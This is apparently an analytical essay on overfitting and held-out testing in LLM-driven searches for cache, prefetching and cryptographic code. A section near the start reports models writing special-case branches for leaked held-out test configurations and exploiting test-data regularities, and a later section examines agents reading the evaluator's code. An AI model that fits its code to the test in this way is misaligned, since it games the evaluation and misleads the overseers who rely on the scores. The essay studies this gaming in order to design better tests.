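All the configurations in the search used the Goldilocks system, and on those the program was 36.5 times as fast as the seed. The held-out configuration used the other system, for which a constant of about nine billion in the program was off by 5. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its program was 46.0 times as fast in the search and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out test.

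**A branch for the held-out test itself.** Three task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. One stated that the test would use a hash function called SHAKE128, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a special path for it:

```
if (rate == 168 && out_bytes == 256) { shake128_fast_path(); }
```

The program was 10.4 times as fast as the seed during the search and 15.7 times as fast on the held-out test. Four winning programs had branches like this, and all four passed, so they count among the 37 successes, not the 16 failures.

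**A method that suits the data in the search.** Three programs had no branch for particular settings but relied on some regularity in the test cases. In one task, the program adds points on a curve into numbered buckets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each bucket its own worker:

```
for (point p in my_bucket) { total = add(total, p); }
```

In the search, the points were spread evenly across buckets, so each worker had about one point to add at a time. In the held-out data, 38% of the points fell into a single bucket. One worker had to add them one after another while the others waited, and the speedup fell from 6.87x to 1.02x.

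The remaining two of the 16 were harmless. In one, Opus 4.7 made a wave simulation 26% faster during the search, with most of the gain on a small grid where arithmetic was the bottleneck. On the held-out grid, both the seed and the new program ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so neither could be much faster. In the other, a number-theoretic transform, memory speed limited performance at the held-out size. These cases resemble what may have happened to the cache policy from Agentic Architect. A failure rate alone would count them as overfitting, so Gallego recommends also reporting the cause of each failure.

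Claude Fable 5, a language model, graded the programs and had to cite specific code or measurements for each grade. A second model regraded 21 of the programs without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15. The two models agreed on 18 of the 21 on the simpler question of whether a program was fitted to the test or harmless. The counts for each type are therefore approximate.

Gallego also repeated three of the searches with Opus 4.7. The new sumcheck program had no branch on *d*, but it had tuned only the number system used in the search, and its held-out speed was 0.89 times the seed's, almost the same as before. The multiplication search found no speedup this time, and the third search again found a real improvement. Three repeats are a small sample, but the sumcheck result suggests that removing a branch and searching again may just produce a program that is tuned to the search workload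 in another way.

A cache policy has fewer opportunities to overfit in obvious ways. It can't read the workload's name, and a condition on particular instruction addresses would be easy to spot in the code. Thresholds and table sizes that happen to suit the access patterns in the search are harder to spot, since every cache policy contains such numbers.

### What happened when Gallego removed the leak

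To test whether the leaked descriptions caused the special branches, Gallego ran new searches on the three affected tasks. Gallego ran each of the three models on each task twice, once with the original description and once with a description that omitted the held-out configuration, which made nine pairs of searches.

With the leak, four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the held-out configuration. Without the leak, all four branches disappeared, but GPT-5.5 added a new one for 32-byte hashes, the held-out size. It did so without being told about that size, because it is part of a public standard. GPT-5.5 had also tuned the other sizes, and the speedup carried over in full.

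The leak had much less effect on how many programs passed. Seven of nine gained at least 5% on the held-out test with the leak, and eight of nine did without it. In the hashing tasks, the held-out configuration used the same core computation as the others, so a general program did well anyway.

The exception that Gallego emphasises is a task from Kyber, an encryption standard, in which the held-out configuration changed the arithmetic. With the leak, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed, and without it at only 0.68 times. Gallego concludes that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise, which is plausible because the program written with the leak did contain a branch for the held-out case. But the other two models did better without the leak. With it, Opus 4.7's program gave wrong answers and Gemini's ran at 0.54 times the seed's speed, while without it they ran at 2.29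 and 2.17 times. Each condition had only one search, so GPT-5.5's change could also be chance. The experiment shows clearly that leaks cause special branches, but not how much they raise the held-out score.

### What makes a test hard to anticipate

A calculation shows why secrecy alone was not enough for the 32-byte hashes. Suppose a program has special branches for $L$ values of a setting. After the search, the tester draws the held-out value at random, and no value has a probability above $\mu$. The chance that a branch matches is then at most $L\mu$. If a match raises the score by at most $\sigma$, the branches raise the held-out score by at most $\sigma L\mu$ on average.

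In the Kyber task, the setting is a number called the modulus, and public encryption standards use only a few moduli, such as 3329, 12289 and 8380417. A program with three branches could cover most of the likely moduli, so $L\mu$ is close to 1 and the test mostly measures whether the model can produce the standard values. If the tester instead draws an input size from 100,000 equally likely values, a program with ten branches has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it.

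Gallego proves a related result for the case where the search does get feedback on randomly drawn values. With *N* draws, the proportion that land on any one value differs from its true probability by at most $\sqrt{\mu/N}$ on average. A special branch can turn that difference into a false gain of at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\mu/N}$, so *L* branches can inflate the score by at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}$$

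With ten branches, 20 draws and 100,000 equally likely values, this is 1.4% of $\sigma$.

Both limits apply only to programs that recognise exact values. A program can also treat all sizes above a million differently, and that condition may cover half the possible tests. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, programs that grouped values into ranges inflated their scores about 47 times as much as programs that recognised single values. The limits also don't apply to methods that rely on evenly spread data, such as the one with the buckets.

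A good held-out test should therefore differ from the search workloads in properties that affect how the program works, such as the distribution of the data or the parts of the code that run, and not just in an unpredictable number. It should also avoid the values that programmers usually pick. Two of Gallego's tests exposed fitted programs because their grids were 192 and 1,536 cells wide, while the programs had special paths for powers of two such as 256 and 1,024. The test also has to measure speed as well as correctness, because eight of the nine programs with neglected branches gave correct answers but ran slower than the seed.

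The SPEC programs are a short public list, and language models' training data probably includes a good deal about them. ArchAgent's prompts also included information about the workloads. A model could therefore choose mechanisms because they suit the published behaviour of a SPEC program such as mcf. It is unlikely to write a branch for a SPEC trace it has never run, because knowing that a program exists doesn't reveal its instruction addresses.

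Researchers can easily check whether a policy depends on particular addresses by shifting every instruction address in a trace by the same large amount and running the policy again. The program's behaviour stays the same, so a general policy should keep nearly all of its gain, with small differences because the shift changes which instructions share a table entry. A policy that depends on specific addresses would lose much of its gain. Testing for the subtler kind of fitting requires programs with different patterns of reuse.

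### Showing the agent the evaluator's code

Many code searches use agents that can open files, including the evaluator's source code. That code usually contains both the scoring rule, which an agent may legitimately need, and the fixed test cases. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how letting agents read this code affected the search for a program that removes noise from signals. They tested their own system, EvoTrias, and single-agent and four-agent versions of another system, CORAL, running each three times with the evaluator's code visible and three times with it hidden.

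They then scored the final programs on the original test cases, on new signals of the same kinds, and on new kinds of signal and noise. Higher scores are better.

| System | Evaluator's code | Original cases | New cases of the same kinds | New kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
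| CORAL, four agents | hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

On average, seeing the code raised the score by 0.093 on the original cases, 0.052 on new cases of the same kinds, and 0.009 on new kinds of case. So a little over half of the apparent advantage carried over to similar signals, and about a tenth to different ones.

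The advantage on the original cases is too large to be chance. In the main experiments with the code hidden, scores on this task typically varied by only about 0.006 between runs of the same system. The results on new kinds of signal are less certain. The single CORAL agent kept an advantage of 0.066 there. The other two systems did worse by 0.020 when they could see the code, but that difference needs confirmation because there were only three runs per setting.

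Ai and colleagues recommend hiding the evaluator's code but giving the agents a description of the objective, the constraints and the meaning of the score. This seems right because some of the benefit from seeing the code was real and probably came from understanding the task. They also tested a geometry problem, packing 26 circles into a square, and found that showing agents the evaluator's code changed the score by less than 1%. The aim there is to solve that single case, so there is nothing to overfit to.

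### Comparing ten searches on held-out cache workloads

Some search methods may produce policies that transfer better than others. *MOSAIC* (Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing its own search method, also called MOSAIC, with nine other configurations on ten memory-intensive SPEC 2006 workloads. Each configuration searched on seven workloads for 260 rounds, then ran its best policy on the other three. The test was repeated for three different splits.

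The table shows MOSAIC and two of the others. IPC is the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to slow workloads.

| Search | IPC on the seven workloads in the search | IPC on the three held-out workloads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 0.4164 | 0.4151 | −0.31% |
| Small code edits by a stronger model | 0.4169 | 0.4102 | −1.6% |
| Small code edits, with the best earlier programs in the prompt | 0.4149 | 0.4050 | −2.4% |

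The other seven configurations lost between 1.0% and 1.6%. These changes can reflect differences between programs as well as overfitting, because they compare the IPC of seven programs with the IPC of three different ones, and some programs are naturally slower than others. Mhapsekar and colleagues chose the splits so that the average difficulty matched, but a loss of 0.31% can't mean much on its own unless that match is accurate to a fraction of a percent.

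The comparison between methods avoids this problem, since all ten used the same splits. MOSAIC was 0.1% slower than the configuration with the stronger model on the workloads in the search, but 1.2% faster on the held-out workloads. So, as with AdaEvolve, the policy with the best search score was not the one that worked best elsewhere. Three splits with three held-out workloads each are still a small sample for a difference of about one percent.

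MOSAIC keeps short notes on which mechanisms helped or failed, instead of filling its prompts with the best programs so far. When progress stalls, it picks two high-scoring policies with dissimilar code and prompts the model to combine them. The configuration that lost the most on held-out workloads included earlier winners in its prompts. Mhapsekar and colleagues suggest that this leads the model to repeat the same designs, but the ten configurations differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

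The results also don't show by how much MOSAIC's policies beat Mockingjay on held-out workloads. The team reports that the policies do better on all ten workloads, but it measures this by peak hit rate, and its data show that many policies with high hit rates run slowly. It also gives Mockingjay's IPC as 0.4147 in one place and its hit rate as 41.47% in another, so one of these may be a mistake. Reporting Mockingjay's IPC on each set of three held-out workloads would allow a direct comparison.

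### How a held-out set becomes a training set

A team can overfit to held-out workloads even if the search never runs a program on them. Suppose the team finishes a search, sees a disappointing held-out score, rewrites the prompt and tries again. The language model never receives the held-out workloads, but the team uses their scores to decide whether to continue. If a useless program has a 5% chance of passing the held-out test, then 14 independent attempts that yield only useless programs have about a 51% chance of at least one pass. A paper that describes only the last attempt would appear to report a clean held-out test.

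Agentic Architect has a mild form of this problem. Kypriotis and colleagues report results over all 11 traces for at least seven evolved cache policies, from different models, search programs and seeds, and present the fastest as their best design. The 11 traces include the six that were held out, so those six had some influence on the choice and were no longer a strictly independent test of the final program. The effect is probably small with so few policies, and a gain of only 0.4% over LRU on the held-out traces gives little sign that the choice favoured them.

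The same thing happens more slowly across a whole field. For years, researchers have developed cache policies on SPEC 2006, published the ones that did well, and built the next ones from them. Mockingjay's design already reflects what worked on those programs, so any search that uses Mockingjay as its seed program is influenced by them, even if it never runs them.

The usual remedy is to divide the workloads into three sets. The search uses the first to score candidates. The team uses the second, as often as it likes, to choose between finished programs, prompts and models. It runs the final program and the seed once on the third, and reports the result whatever it is. If the team changes the program after that, the third set becomes part of the second, and the next version needs new workloads for its final test.

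New workloads are easier to obtain in processor research than in many other fields, because anyone can record a trace of another program. Ideally, someone outside the team would choose the programs after the policy is final, much as a championship can score its entries on traces that the contestants haven't seen. This test needs little computing compared with the search. Testing Policy31 and Mockingjay on 20 new traces at full length would take 40 simulations of roughly half a day each, which can run in parallel.

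## Which workloads produce the average gain?

An average gain over new workloads can still come almost entirely from one of them. Suppose a policy speeds up one program by 20% and leaves 18 others unchanged. Its geometric-mean speedup is 1.0%, close to Policy31's margin over Mockingjay. The geometric mean dampens large speedups only slightly, since the ordinary average here would be 1.1%.

### Leaving out one workload at a time

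The simplest check is to drop each workload in turn and recompute the average. With the log ratios $d_i$ from the paired comparison and their mean $\bar d$ over *n* workloads, workload *i* supplies a fraction $d_i/(n\bar d)$ of the total gain, and the mean without it is

$$\bar d_{-i} = \frac{n\bar d - d_i}{n-1}$$

If the lowest of these *n* means is close to zero or negative, one workload carries the result.

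For example, in the first version of their Agentic Architect paper, from April 2026, Kypriotis and colleagues reported that their evolved branch predictor was 1.100 times as fast as Bimodal over 11 traces, and that its seed program was 1.085 times as fast. On gobmk, a program that plays Go, the evolved predictor improved speed by a factor of 1.147.

1. The evolved predictor's overall gain over its seed is 1.100 / 1.085 = 1.0138, which has a logarithm of 0.0137.
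2. Over 11 traces, the logarithms must add up to 11 × 0.0137 = 0.151.
3. The logarithm of 1.147 is 0.137, so gobmk supplies about 90% of the total.
4. The other ten traces share the remaining 0.014, an average gain of about 0.14% each.

Without gobmk, the average gain falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a small difference between two rounded averages. Allowing for rounding, gobmk's share of the total gain could be anywhere from 85% to 98%. The average gain on the other ten traces could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.24%, which is very little even at the top of the range.

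An average gain of 0.14% can also include slowdowns. For example, five of the ten traces could be 2% faster and the other five 1.7% slower. The gobmk trace was almost certainly used in the search, since a 14.7% gain on a held-out trace would have raised the held-out average well above the reported 1.001.

A gain concentrated in one workload can still be real. A predictor that makes gobmk 15% faster may also help other programs with similar branches, and a designer might want it for them. But the evidence supports a claim only about gobmk, and the next test should use programs that resemble it. A confidence interval across workloads wouldn't establish a general gain either, because when one workload supplies the whole gain, the mean equals its standard error and the 95% interval always includes zero.

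Removing the best workload lowers any average, so a small drop is expected. If 19 log ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, dropping the highest typically lowers the mean by about 0.2 points. A fall from 0.9% to 0.7% would be ordinary, unlike the branch predictor's fall from 1.4% to 0.14%.

The check can also miss a gain that comes from two similar workloads, because dropping one leaves the other to keep the average high. Researchers should therefore drop all the slices of a program together. SPEC 2006 and SPEC 2017 both include versions of mcf and gcc, so a test on both suites should drop both versions of each program together.

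### Does one workload carry Policy31's lead?

Gupta and colleagues' results from tuning Policy31 separately for each workload limit how much one workload can have contributed to the 0.9% lead. The tuning search could always keep the original constants, so it should not have made any workload slower. The tuned version's largest gain over Mockingjay was 8.1%, on mcf_46B, so the untuned policy should have gained no more than that on any workload.

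A workload with that gain would account for 44% of Policy31's total gain, and the other 18 would still average about 0.5%. So no single workload accounts for most of the lead, although two such workloads could account for 88% of it.

The tuned version passes by a wider margin. Mcf_46B supplies about 17% of the tuned version's total gain, and removing that workload lowers its average lead over Mockingjay only from 2.4% to about 2.1%.

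### How a sensitive workload steers the search

A workload that dominates the average also influences which candidates the search keeps. Suppose a search for a cache policy scores candidates by their geometric mean speedup on five traces, and one candidate speeds up the most sensitive trace by 10% but slows each of the others by 2%. The score rises by 0.3%, so the search keeps the candidate. If the final test has 11 traces, and the candidate speeds up one by 10% but slows each of the other ten by 2%, the geometric mean falls by 1.0%.

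In a search on five traces, xalancbmk, a program that transforms XML documents, can change the score by 9% because its speed varies by 54% between policies. A trace whose speed hardly depends on the policy has almost no effect. This may be why Agentic Architect's policy lost 4% over the full set of traces when xalancbmk replaced gcc in the search. A 4% drop from the best policy's 1.062 would put it at about 1.02 relative to LRU, well below Mockingjay's 1.056.

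The swap also removed gcc, so some of the loss may come from leaving gcc's patterns out of the search. Adding xalancbmk while keeping gcc would separate the two explanations.

Using more traces is a better remedy than leaving out every sensitive workload, because sensitive workloads are the ones on which a better policy can make a difference. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Kypriotis and colleagues searched on 58 traces for cache replacement and prefetching. With that many traces, a 54% swing on one changes the score by only about 0.7%.

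They also dropped a SPEC 2017 trace, 607.cactuBSSN_s, because its speed depended on the replacement policy in the short search runs but not in the billion-instruction runs. A search that included this trace could have optimized for a gain that didn't exist at full length.

Before a search starts, teams can run a few published policies on every workload, at both the short and the full length. The workloads where the policies' results differ most will dominate the score. If the results for a workload differ only in the short runs, the team should replace that workload or simulate it for longer.

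Another option is to divide each workload's log gain by the amount it typically varies between policies, so that no workload dominates. The resulting score is no longer a speedup, and it would give more weight to tiny changes on workloads that are insensitive to the policy. A team could limit this effect by setting a minimum value for the divisor, then use the score to guide the search and still report the ordinary geometric mean.

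### A 0.3% win that contains a loss

In August 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues reported a 0.3% lead for ArchAgent v2 over BertiGO, the human-designed winner of the 4th Data Prefetching Championship, under the championship's rules and scoring. That lead combines gains and losses across different versions of the same processor.

The championship's website, DPC4, defines three configurations. One has a single core with full memory bandwidth, 4,800 million transfers per second. Another has a single core with 800 million, and the last has four cores that share 4,800 million. All three use the same baseline, with the prefetchers Berti at the first cache level and Pythia at the second. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three configurations' scores.

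| Configuration | Evolved design compared with BertiGO |
|---|---|
| One core, full bandwidth | about 0.5% faster (inferred) |
| One core, low bandwidth | about 2% faster |
| Four cores | about 1.5% slower |
| Overall score | 0.3% faster |

With low bandwidth, the evolved design gained 4.6% over the baseline and BertiGO gained 2.6%. Overall, the evolved design gained 3.8%. The full-bandwidth figure is calculated from these three, and because they are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 0% to 1%.

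The search ran on the traces the organisers had disclosed to contestants. In the single-core search runs, the simulator measured 60 million instructions per trace, compared with 200 million in the final evaluation. According to DPC4, the final set contains all the disclosed traces plus some hidden ones, so it was only partly new, although Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as held out. BertiGO's designers had also worked with the disclosed traces, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour either side. But a 0.3% lead on the combined set could come from a larger lead on the disclosed traces and a tie or a loss on the hidden ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether the lead holds on the hidden traces.

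Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the four-core loss to the order of the search. They evolved the prefetcher for each cache level separately, using only single-core runs, and then all three together. In that stage they counted the low-bandwidth configuration twice, as a stand-in for four cores sharing one memory channel. Because four-core simulations are slow, they used them only in the final stage of the search.

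The single-core run is a reasonable stand-in for bandwidth, since four cores sharing 4,800 million transfers have 1,200 million each on average. But with only one core running, its prefetches can't push another core's data out of the shared cache, so a search that rewards prefetching on one core could easily miss that harm.

The loss may even make a design slower than the baseline. *Pushing the Limits of the Berti Prefetcher* (Singh, Navarro-Torres and Ros) reports that BertiGO had no speedup over the baseline on a random selection of four-core mixes. If BertiGO also has no speedup on the final traces, a design 1.5% slower than BertiGO would be slower than the prefetchers the search started from.

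The evolved design lost on four cores, where its human-designed rival, BertiGO, was also weak. Neither design was tuned much for that configuration. Singh and colleagues switched off several of BertiGO's features and left proper multi-core tuning for later.

The four-core result also depends on the mix of programs. The evolved design beat earlier prefetchers when all four traces came from Google or all four were AI workloads, but it lost when the traces came from different suites.

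### Human designs have uneven gains too

Singh and colleagues' results for BertiGO on the disclosed traces show a similar concentration. Its average gains over the baseline were 10.4% with full bandwidth and 4.5% with low bandwidth, but they varied widely between types of program:

| Workloads | Gain with full bandwidth | Gain with low bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 30.3% | 4.0% |
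| SPEC 2017 | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Graph processing | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Google traces | 0.2% | 2.0% |

If the four groups were weighted equally, the AI workloads would supply about 60% of the log gain with full bandwidth. Without them, the average gain would fall from about 12% to 6%. One mechanism, which uses the path of recent instructions to tell patterns apart, improved the speedup on traces of the language model Llama by 20 to 50%.

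With low bandwidth, SPEC has the largest gain instead. A likely reason is that many AI programs read long streams of data. A prefetcher can request that data earlier, but it can't make memory deliver more of it per second. The workloads that contribute most to the average gain can therefore change with the simulated machine, so researchers should repeat the leave-one-out check for each configuration.

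### When does the order depend on the weights?

The championship gives each configuration a third of the weight, which is a convenient rule for a contest but not a measurement of how people use processors. Other weights would give a different margin, and some would give a different winner. The table uses the approximate leads from the championship comparison:

| Weights | Evolved design compared with BertiGO |
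|---|---|
| One third for each configuration | 0.3% faster |
| Two thirds low bandwidth, one third full bandwidth, no four-core runs | about 1.5% faster |
| Half four-core, a quarter for each single-core configuration | about 0.2% slower |
| Four-core only | about 1.5% slower |

The second row uses the weights from the search's joint single-core stage. If the two single-core configurations split the remaining weight equally, BertiGO wins when the four-core configuration has more than about 44% of the total weight.

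Researchers can reasonably choose different weights. At the championship, Akanksha Jain of Google, a co-author of both ArchAgent papers, argued that researchers should test all prefetchers with limited bandwidth because this better reflects modern computing, according to Computer Architecture Today. That would favour the evolved design. But she also described data centres in which threads move between cores and each core switches among many applications. The four-core mixes from different suites are probably the closest match to those conditions, and BertiGO was faster on them.

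So "better than BertiGO" is accurate for the contest score, but a claim about processors in general must also state the intended use. A team can avoid choosing convenient weights by fixing them before it sees the results, or by reporting the range of weights under which its design wins. Neither precaution is needed when a design leads in every configuration. Policy31, for example, beat Mockingjay both with and without prefetching, so it would stay ahead however those two averages were weighted.

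A program with more traces also gets more weight in an average over traces, whether or not the team intended it. In the October version of Agentic Architect, 72 of the 213 traces for cache replacement and prefetching come from Ligra, a suite of graph programs. Ligra therefore gets 34% of the weight, though it supplies only 13 of the 57 programs, or 23%. Averaging the traces within each program first, as for the interval, gives each program equal weight.

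### What a useful breakdown shows

A paper should include a table of every workload's speed under the new design, the best earlier design and LRU, with enough digits to compute the ratios. The comparison with LRU shows whether a workload has any room for improvement.

A new design is progress only if it beats the best earlier one. A chart of gains over LRU can hide a loss to that earlier design, because both may be much faster than LRU. Agentic Architect's cache policy ran xalancbmk 1.49 times as fast as LRU. But speeds varied by 54% among the policies compared, so if LRU was the slowest, another policy ran about 1.54 times as fast as LRU and was 3% faster than Agentic Architect's.

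The breakdown should also state how many workloads run slower than under the best earlier design, and by how much. Two designs can both gain 1% on average while one slows a particular program by 8%. The average is irrelevant to someone who mainly runs that program. A chip designer might reasonably prefer a smaller average gain with no large losses.

Finally, each speedup should come with a measurement of what the mechanism was supposed to change, such as cache misses for a replacement policy or mispredicted branches for a branch predictor. For example, with four cores, Kypriotis and colleagues' evolved first-level prefetcher was 6.7% faster than MLOP, the best earlier design they tested at that level. It made 1.37 billion useful prefetches compared with MLOP's 1.23 billion, 40.7% of its prefetches were useful compared with 35.9%, and the share of loads that found their data in the first-level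 cache rose from 87.5% to 90.2%. These changes fit the claimed cause, but they are also averages, and reporting them for each mix would be more convincing.

Improving a diagnostic measure doesn't necessarily make a program faster. On wrf, a weather-forecasting program, the evolved branch predictor cut mispredictions by a factor of 3.5, but the program ran no faster, possibly because mispredictions were already rare. If they fell from 0.35 to 0.10 per thousand instructions and each delayed the processor by 20 cycles, the saving would be 5 cycles per thousand instructions, or at most 0.5% for a program that completes one instruction per cycle. If the processor was waiting for memory during those cycles anyway, the saving could be zero.

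The wrf result shows that the predictor improved and that wrf's speed depends on something else. Without the misprediction count, a reader would see no gain and might conclude that the mechanism had failed on that trace. For branch prediction in the October version, Kypriotis and colleagues used only traces with at least three mispredictions per thousand instructions, where a better predictor is more likely to affect speed.

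Jain explained that speed on Google's traces in the prefetching championship depends mainly on how quickly the processor receives instructions, which hides how much a better data prefetcher could help. BertiGO's 0.2% gain on those traces with full bandwidth may therefore reflect the simulated machine's instruction supply more than the quality of the prefetcher's predictions.

A speedup without the expected change in the diagnostic also needs an explanation. If gobmk ran 15% faster with the same number of mispredictions, something other than better prediction must have caused the speedup, possibly a fault in the simulator. For cache policies, however, the miss count alone can be misleading. The prompt in the October version encouraged the model to accept more misses overall if that avoided the misses that delay the processor most. A good policy of that kind could be faster despite more misses,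 so the number to check is the time the processor spends waiting for memory.

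## What does a result on one benchmark suite show?

In ArchAgent's results, the Mockingjay policy did well on one suite and badly on another. It was the best human design on SPEC 2006, 7.0% faster than LRU with prefetching on. On 11 of Google's data-centre traces, also with prefetching, Gupta and colleagues found it 9.5% slower than LRU. SHiP, an older policy, was 2.9% faster than LRU on those traces, and Policy61 and Policy62, which the search evolved on the same traces, were 5.4% and 8.2% faster.

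Moving from SPEC to Google's traces cut Mockingjay's speed relative to LRU by about 15%, more than 15 times Policy31's lead over Mockingjay. Gupta and colleagues report no result for Policy31 on the Google traces. Policy31 keeps Mockingjay's reuse prediction, so it may have the same weakness. If it stayed 0.9% ahead of Mockingjay there, it would still be 8.7% slower than LRU. To match SHiP, it would have to be 13.7% faster than Mockingjay. The best human design differs between suites, so a claim to beat it has to specify the suite.

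### What else changed between the two tests

The programs were not the only difference:

| | SPEC 2006 test | Google test |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 1 | 4 |
| Last-level cache | 2 MiB | 8 MiB, shared |
| Memory bandwidth | 25.6 GB/s | 25.6 GB/s, shared |
| Instructions in the final run | 1 billion | 75 million |
| Work on each core | a slice of one program | threads of the same program, which take turns |

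Each core has the same amount of cache in both tests but only a quarter of the memory bandwidth in the Google test. The number of cores is unlikely to explain the reversal on its own, because Gupta and colleagues say that Mockingjay also clearly wins on multi-core SPEC tests. The short run is more likely to have contributed, because it may give Mockingjay too little time to learn.

Two more experiments would help separate these explanations. The first is to run Mockingjay and LRU on four-core SPEC mixes for only 75 million instructions. The second is to run them on a single thread from each Google program, on one core with 2 MiB of cache, for as long as the trace lasts. If Mockingjay still performs worse than LRU in the second experiment, the programs themselves are probably the main cause.

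### Why data-centre programs behave differently

Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the deep call stacks, many threads and frequent context switches in Google's programs. They also note that SPEC programs have much smaller instruction footprints, meaning they run through far less code.

A large footprint matters because caches hold instructions as well as data. When a program's active code doesn't fit in the small caches near the core, the processor has to fetch instructions from the last-level cache, where they compete with data for space. If the replacement policy evicts them, the core may have nothing to execute until they return from memory. People who designed policies on SPEC had little reason to protect instructions.

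With a large footprint, more instructions also share each entry in the predictor's table and interfere with each other's predictions. Policy62 gives each entry a 3-bit tag that partly identifies the instruction it belongs to. If the tag doesn't match, the policy resets the entry instead of using another instruction's prediction.

In programs with deep call stacks, the same instruction can serve different purposes. A routine that copies memory might copy a small table that the program soon reads again, then a long stream that it reads only once. Mockingjay identifies both by the same instruction address and learns an average that suits neither. Policy61 keeps Mockingjay's core algorithm but combines the address with a record of the instructions that led to it. It ran about 16% faster than Mockingjay on the Google traces.

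The published line of code raises a doubt about the call-stack explanation, despite what looks like good evidence for it. The code rotates the stored history by one bit and mixes in the new address, but never removes the older addresses. Unless other code clears the history, two visits to an instruction by the same recent path will get different identifiers if anything earlier was different. In that case, Policy61 may often be predicting from identifiers it has hardly seen. Some of its gain could come from weakening Mockingjay's predictions, which were hurting performance on these programs, rather than from knowing the caller. Replacing the history with random numbers would test this.

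In a context switch, the operating system stops one thread and runs another on the same core. Little of the new thread's code or data is in the small caches, and the branch predictor's table holds entries from other threads.

*DCPerf* (Su, Dhanotia and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences on real servers. DCPerf is a benchmark suite that Meta built to resemble its own data-centre programs. The Instagram and Facebook web applications missed the first-level instruction cache 55 and 39 times per thousand instructions, while ten SPEC CPU 2017 programs missed it between 1 and 9 times. Meta's caching service has much less code than the web applications but missed 56 times, because its many threads switch often. The two groups overlap, since Meta's data-processing workload missed only 7 times, fewer than SPEC's gcc. A policy that suits one data-centre program may therefore not suit the rest.

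### Can SPEC predict data-centre results?

Su and colleagues also tested how well each suite predicts the speed of new servers on Meta's production work. For a server with 176 logical cores, SPEC 2006 overestimated performance by 20.4% and SPEC 2017 by 27.8%, compared with 3.3% for DCPerf. But for two earlier servers, with 52 and 72 logical cores, SPEC 2006 was within 4%. DCPerf has an advantage in this comparison because the team tuned it to match the same production programs.

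SPEC also ranked two processors in the wrong order. Meta was considering an ARM processor with a relatively small instruction cache. In performance per watt, it beat Meta's existing x86 server on SPEC 2017 but was 57% behind on DCPerf. These measurements come from real machines, so reversals between suites also happen outside simulation.

A search on the wrong benchmark suite can miss real gains as well as report narrow ones. One processor maker used DCPerf to improve its cache replacement algorithm. The change made Facebook's web application 2.9% faster in production and cut its first-level instruction-cache misses by 36%, but Su and colleagues saw no noticeable change on SPEC 2017. A code search that scored candidates on SPEC would probably have discarded this improvement, although the speedup is about three times as large as Policy31's lead.

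### How a field fits its own suite

SPEC has retired SPEC 2006 and set November 2026 as the retirement date for its successor, CPU 2017. In May, SPEC (2026) released CPU 2026, which has 52 benchmarks and more than twice as much source code as CPU 2017. The new programs include a Python interpreter and a compiler, and the suite now covers areas such as databases. But it still measures compute-intensive performance, and SPEC is working with specialists from 13 organisations on a separate benchmark for data-centre systems.

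Researchers keep using SPEC 2006 because it lets them compare new policies with old ones and because traces from the 2017 championship are available. In October 2026, Mhapsekar and colleagues still used only SPEC 2006 to evolve and test the CacheForge policies. Their main IPC result comes from the five programs with the highest miss rates. To check for overfitting, they ran a search on five workloads and tested the result on all 28 SPEC traces, but they reported the hit rate, which is a poor guide to speed.

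A simple model shows how much this reuse could fit the field's designs to the suite. Suppose the gain from each new idea has two parts, one that would appear on any similar program and one specific to the suite's programs. Researchers see only the total and build on the ideas with the highest totals. If both parts average zero across all ideas and vary equally, about half of the gain from a typical chosen idea is specific to the suite. More accurate measurements on the same programs won't remove that half, because it is a real gain on those programs.

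If this applied to Mockingjay, 3.5 percentage points of its 7.0% gain over LRU would be specific to SPEC 2006. A new design that gained 5% over LRU both on SPEC 2006 and elsewhere would then do worse than Mockingjay on SPEC 2006 (5% against 7%) but better elsewhere (5% against 3.5%). A search that scored designs on SPEC 2006 would reject the new design, even though it is the better one in general.

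The actual share could be much smaller than half. Repeated use of a test set did little harm in the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied. Mockingjay's loss on the Google traces doesn't determine that share, because those programs differ so much from SPEC that even a policy not fitted to SPEC might fail on them.

CPU 2026 would be a better test. Its programs are more like those in SPEC 2006, and nobody could have used it to design Mockingjay, which dates from 2022. Researchers could record traces of its memory-intensive programs and run LRU, SHiP, Hawkeye, Mockingjay and Policy31 on them with the original single-core settings. If each policy beats its predecessor by about as much as it did on SPEC 2006, the policies have not been fitted much to that suite. If the gaps are smaller, and the new programs leave as much room for improvement, some of the past progress was specific to SPEC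 2006.

Policy31's 0.9% lead supports only the claim that the search improved on Mockingjay for a set of memory-intensive SPEC 2006 programs on one simulated core. This is an impressive result for the search method, because experts had worked on these programs for years and left little room for improvement. But it is unknown how much of the gain is general, and the result provides almost no evidence about servers.

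### The case for specialised policies

One response is to search for policies suited to particular programs instead of policies that work everywhere. Gupta and colleagues argue that the effort of designing policies by hand pushed the field towards general ones that perform adequately on everything but are rarely the best for any one program. If a search takes days instead of months, a company could develop a separate policy for an important database or AI model.

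In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) go further and explicitly give up on "universal" policies. Their system, PolicySmith, searches for a new policy for each combination of workload, hardware and objective. They tested it on software caches for stored data, where replacing a policy only requires new code.

Each PolicySmith search began with two simple policies, LRU and one that evicts the least often used item. A small language model then wrote 500 versions of a function that ranks the items in the cache, and the evaluator scored each version on a single trace. The team ran eight searches, each on a different trace, for about $7 in total model fees. The best version from each search matched or beat all 14 existing policies in the comparison on the trace used for that search.

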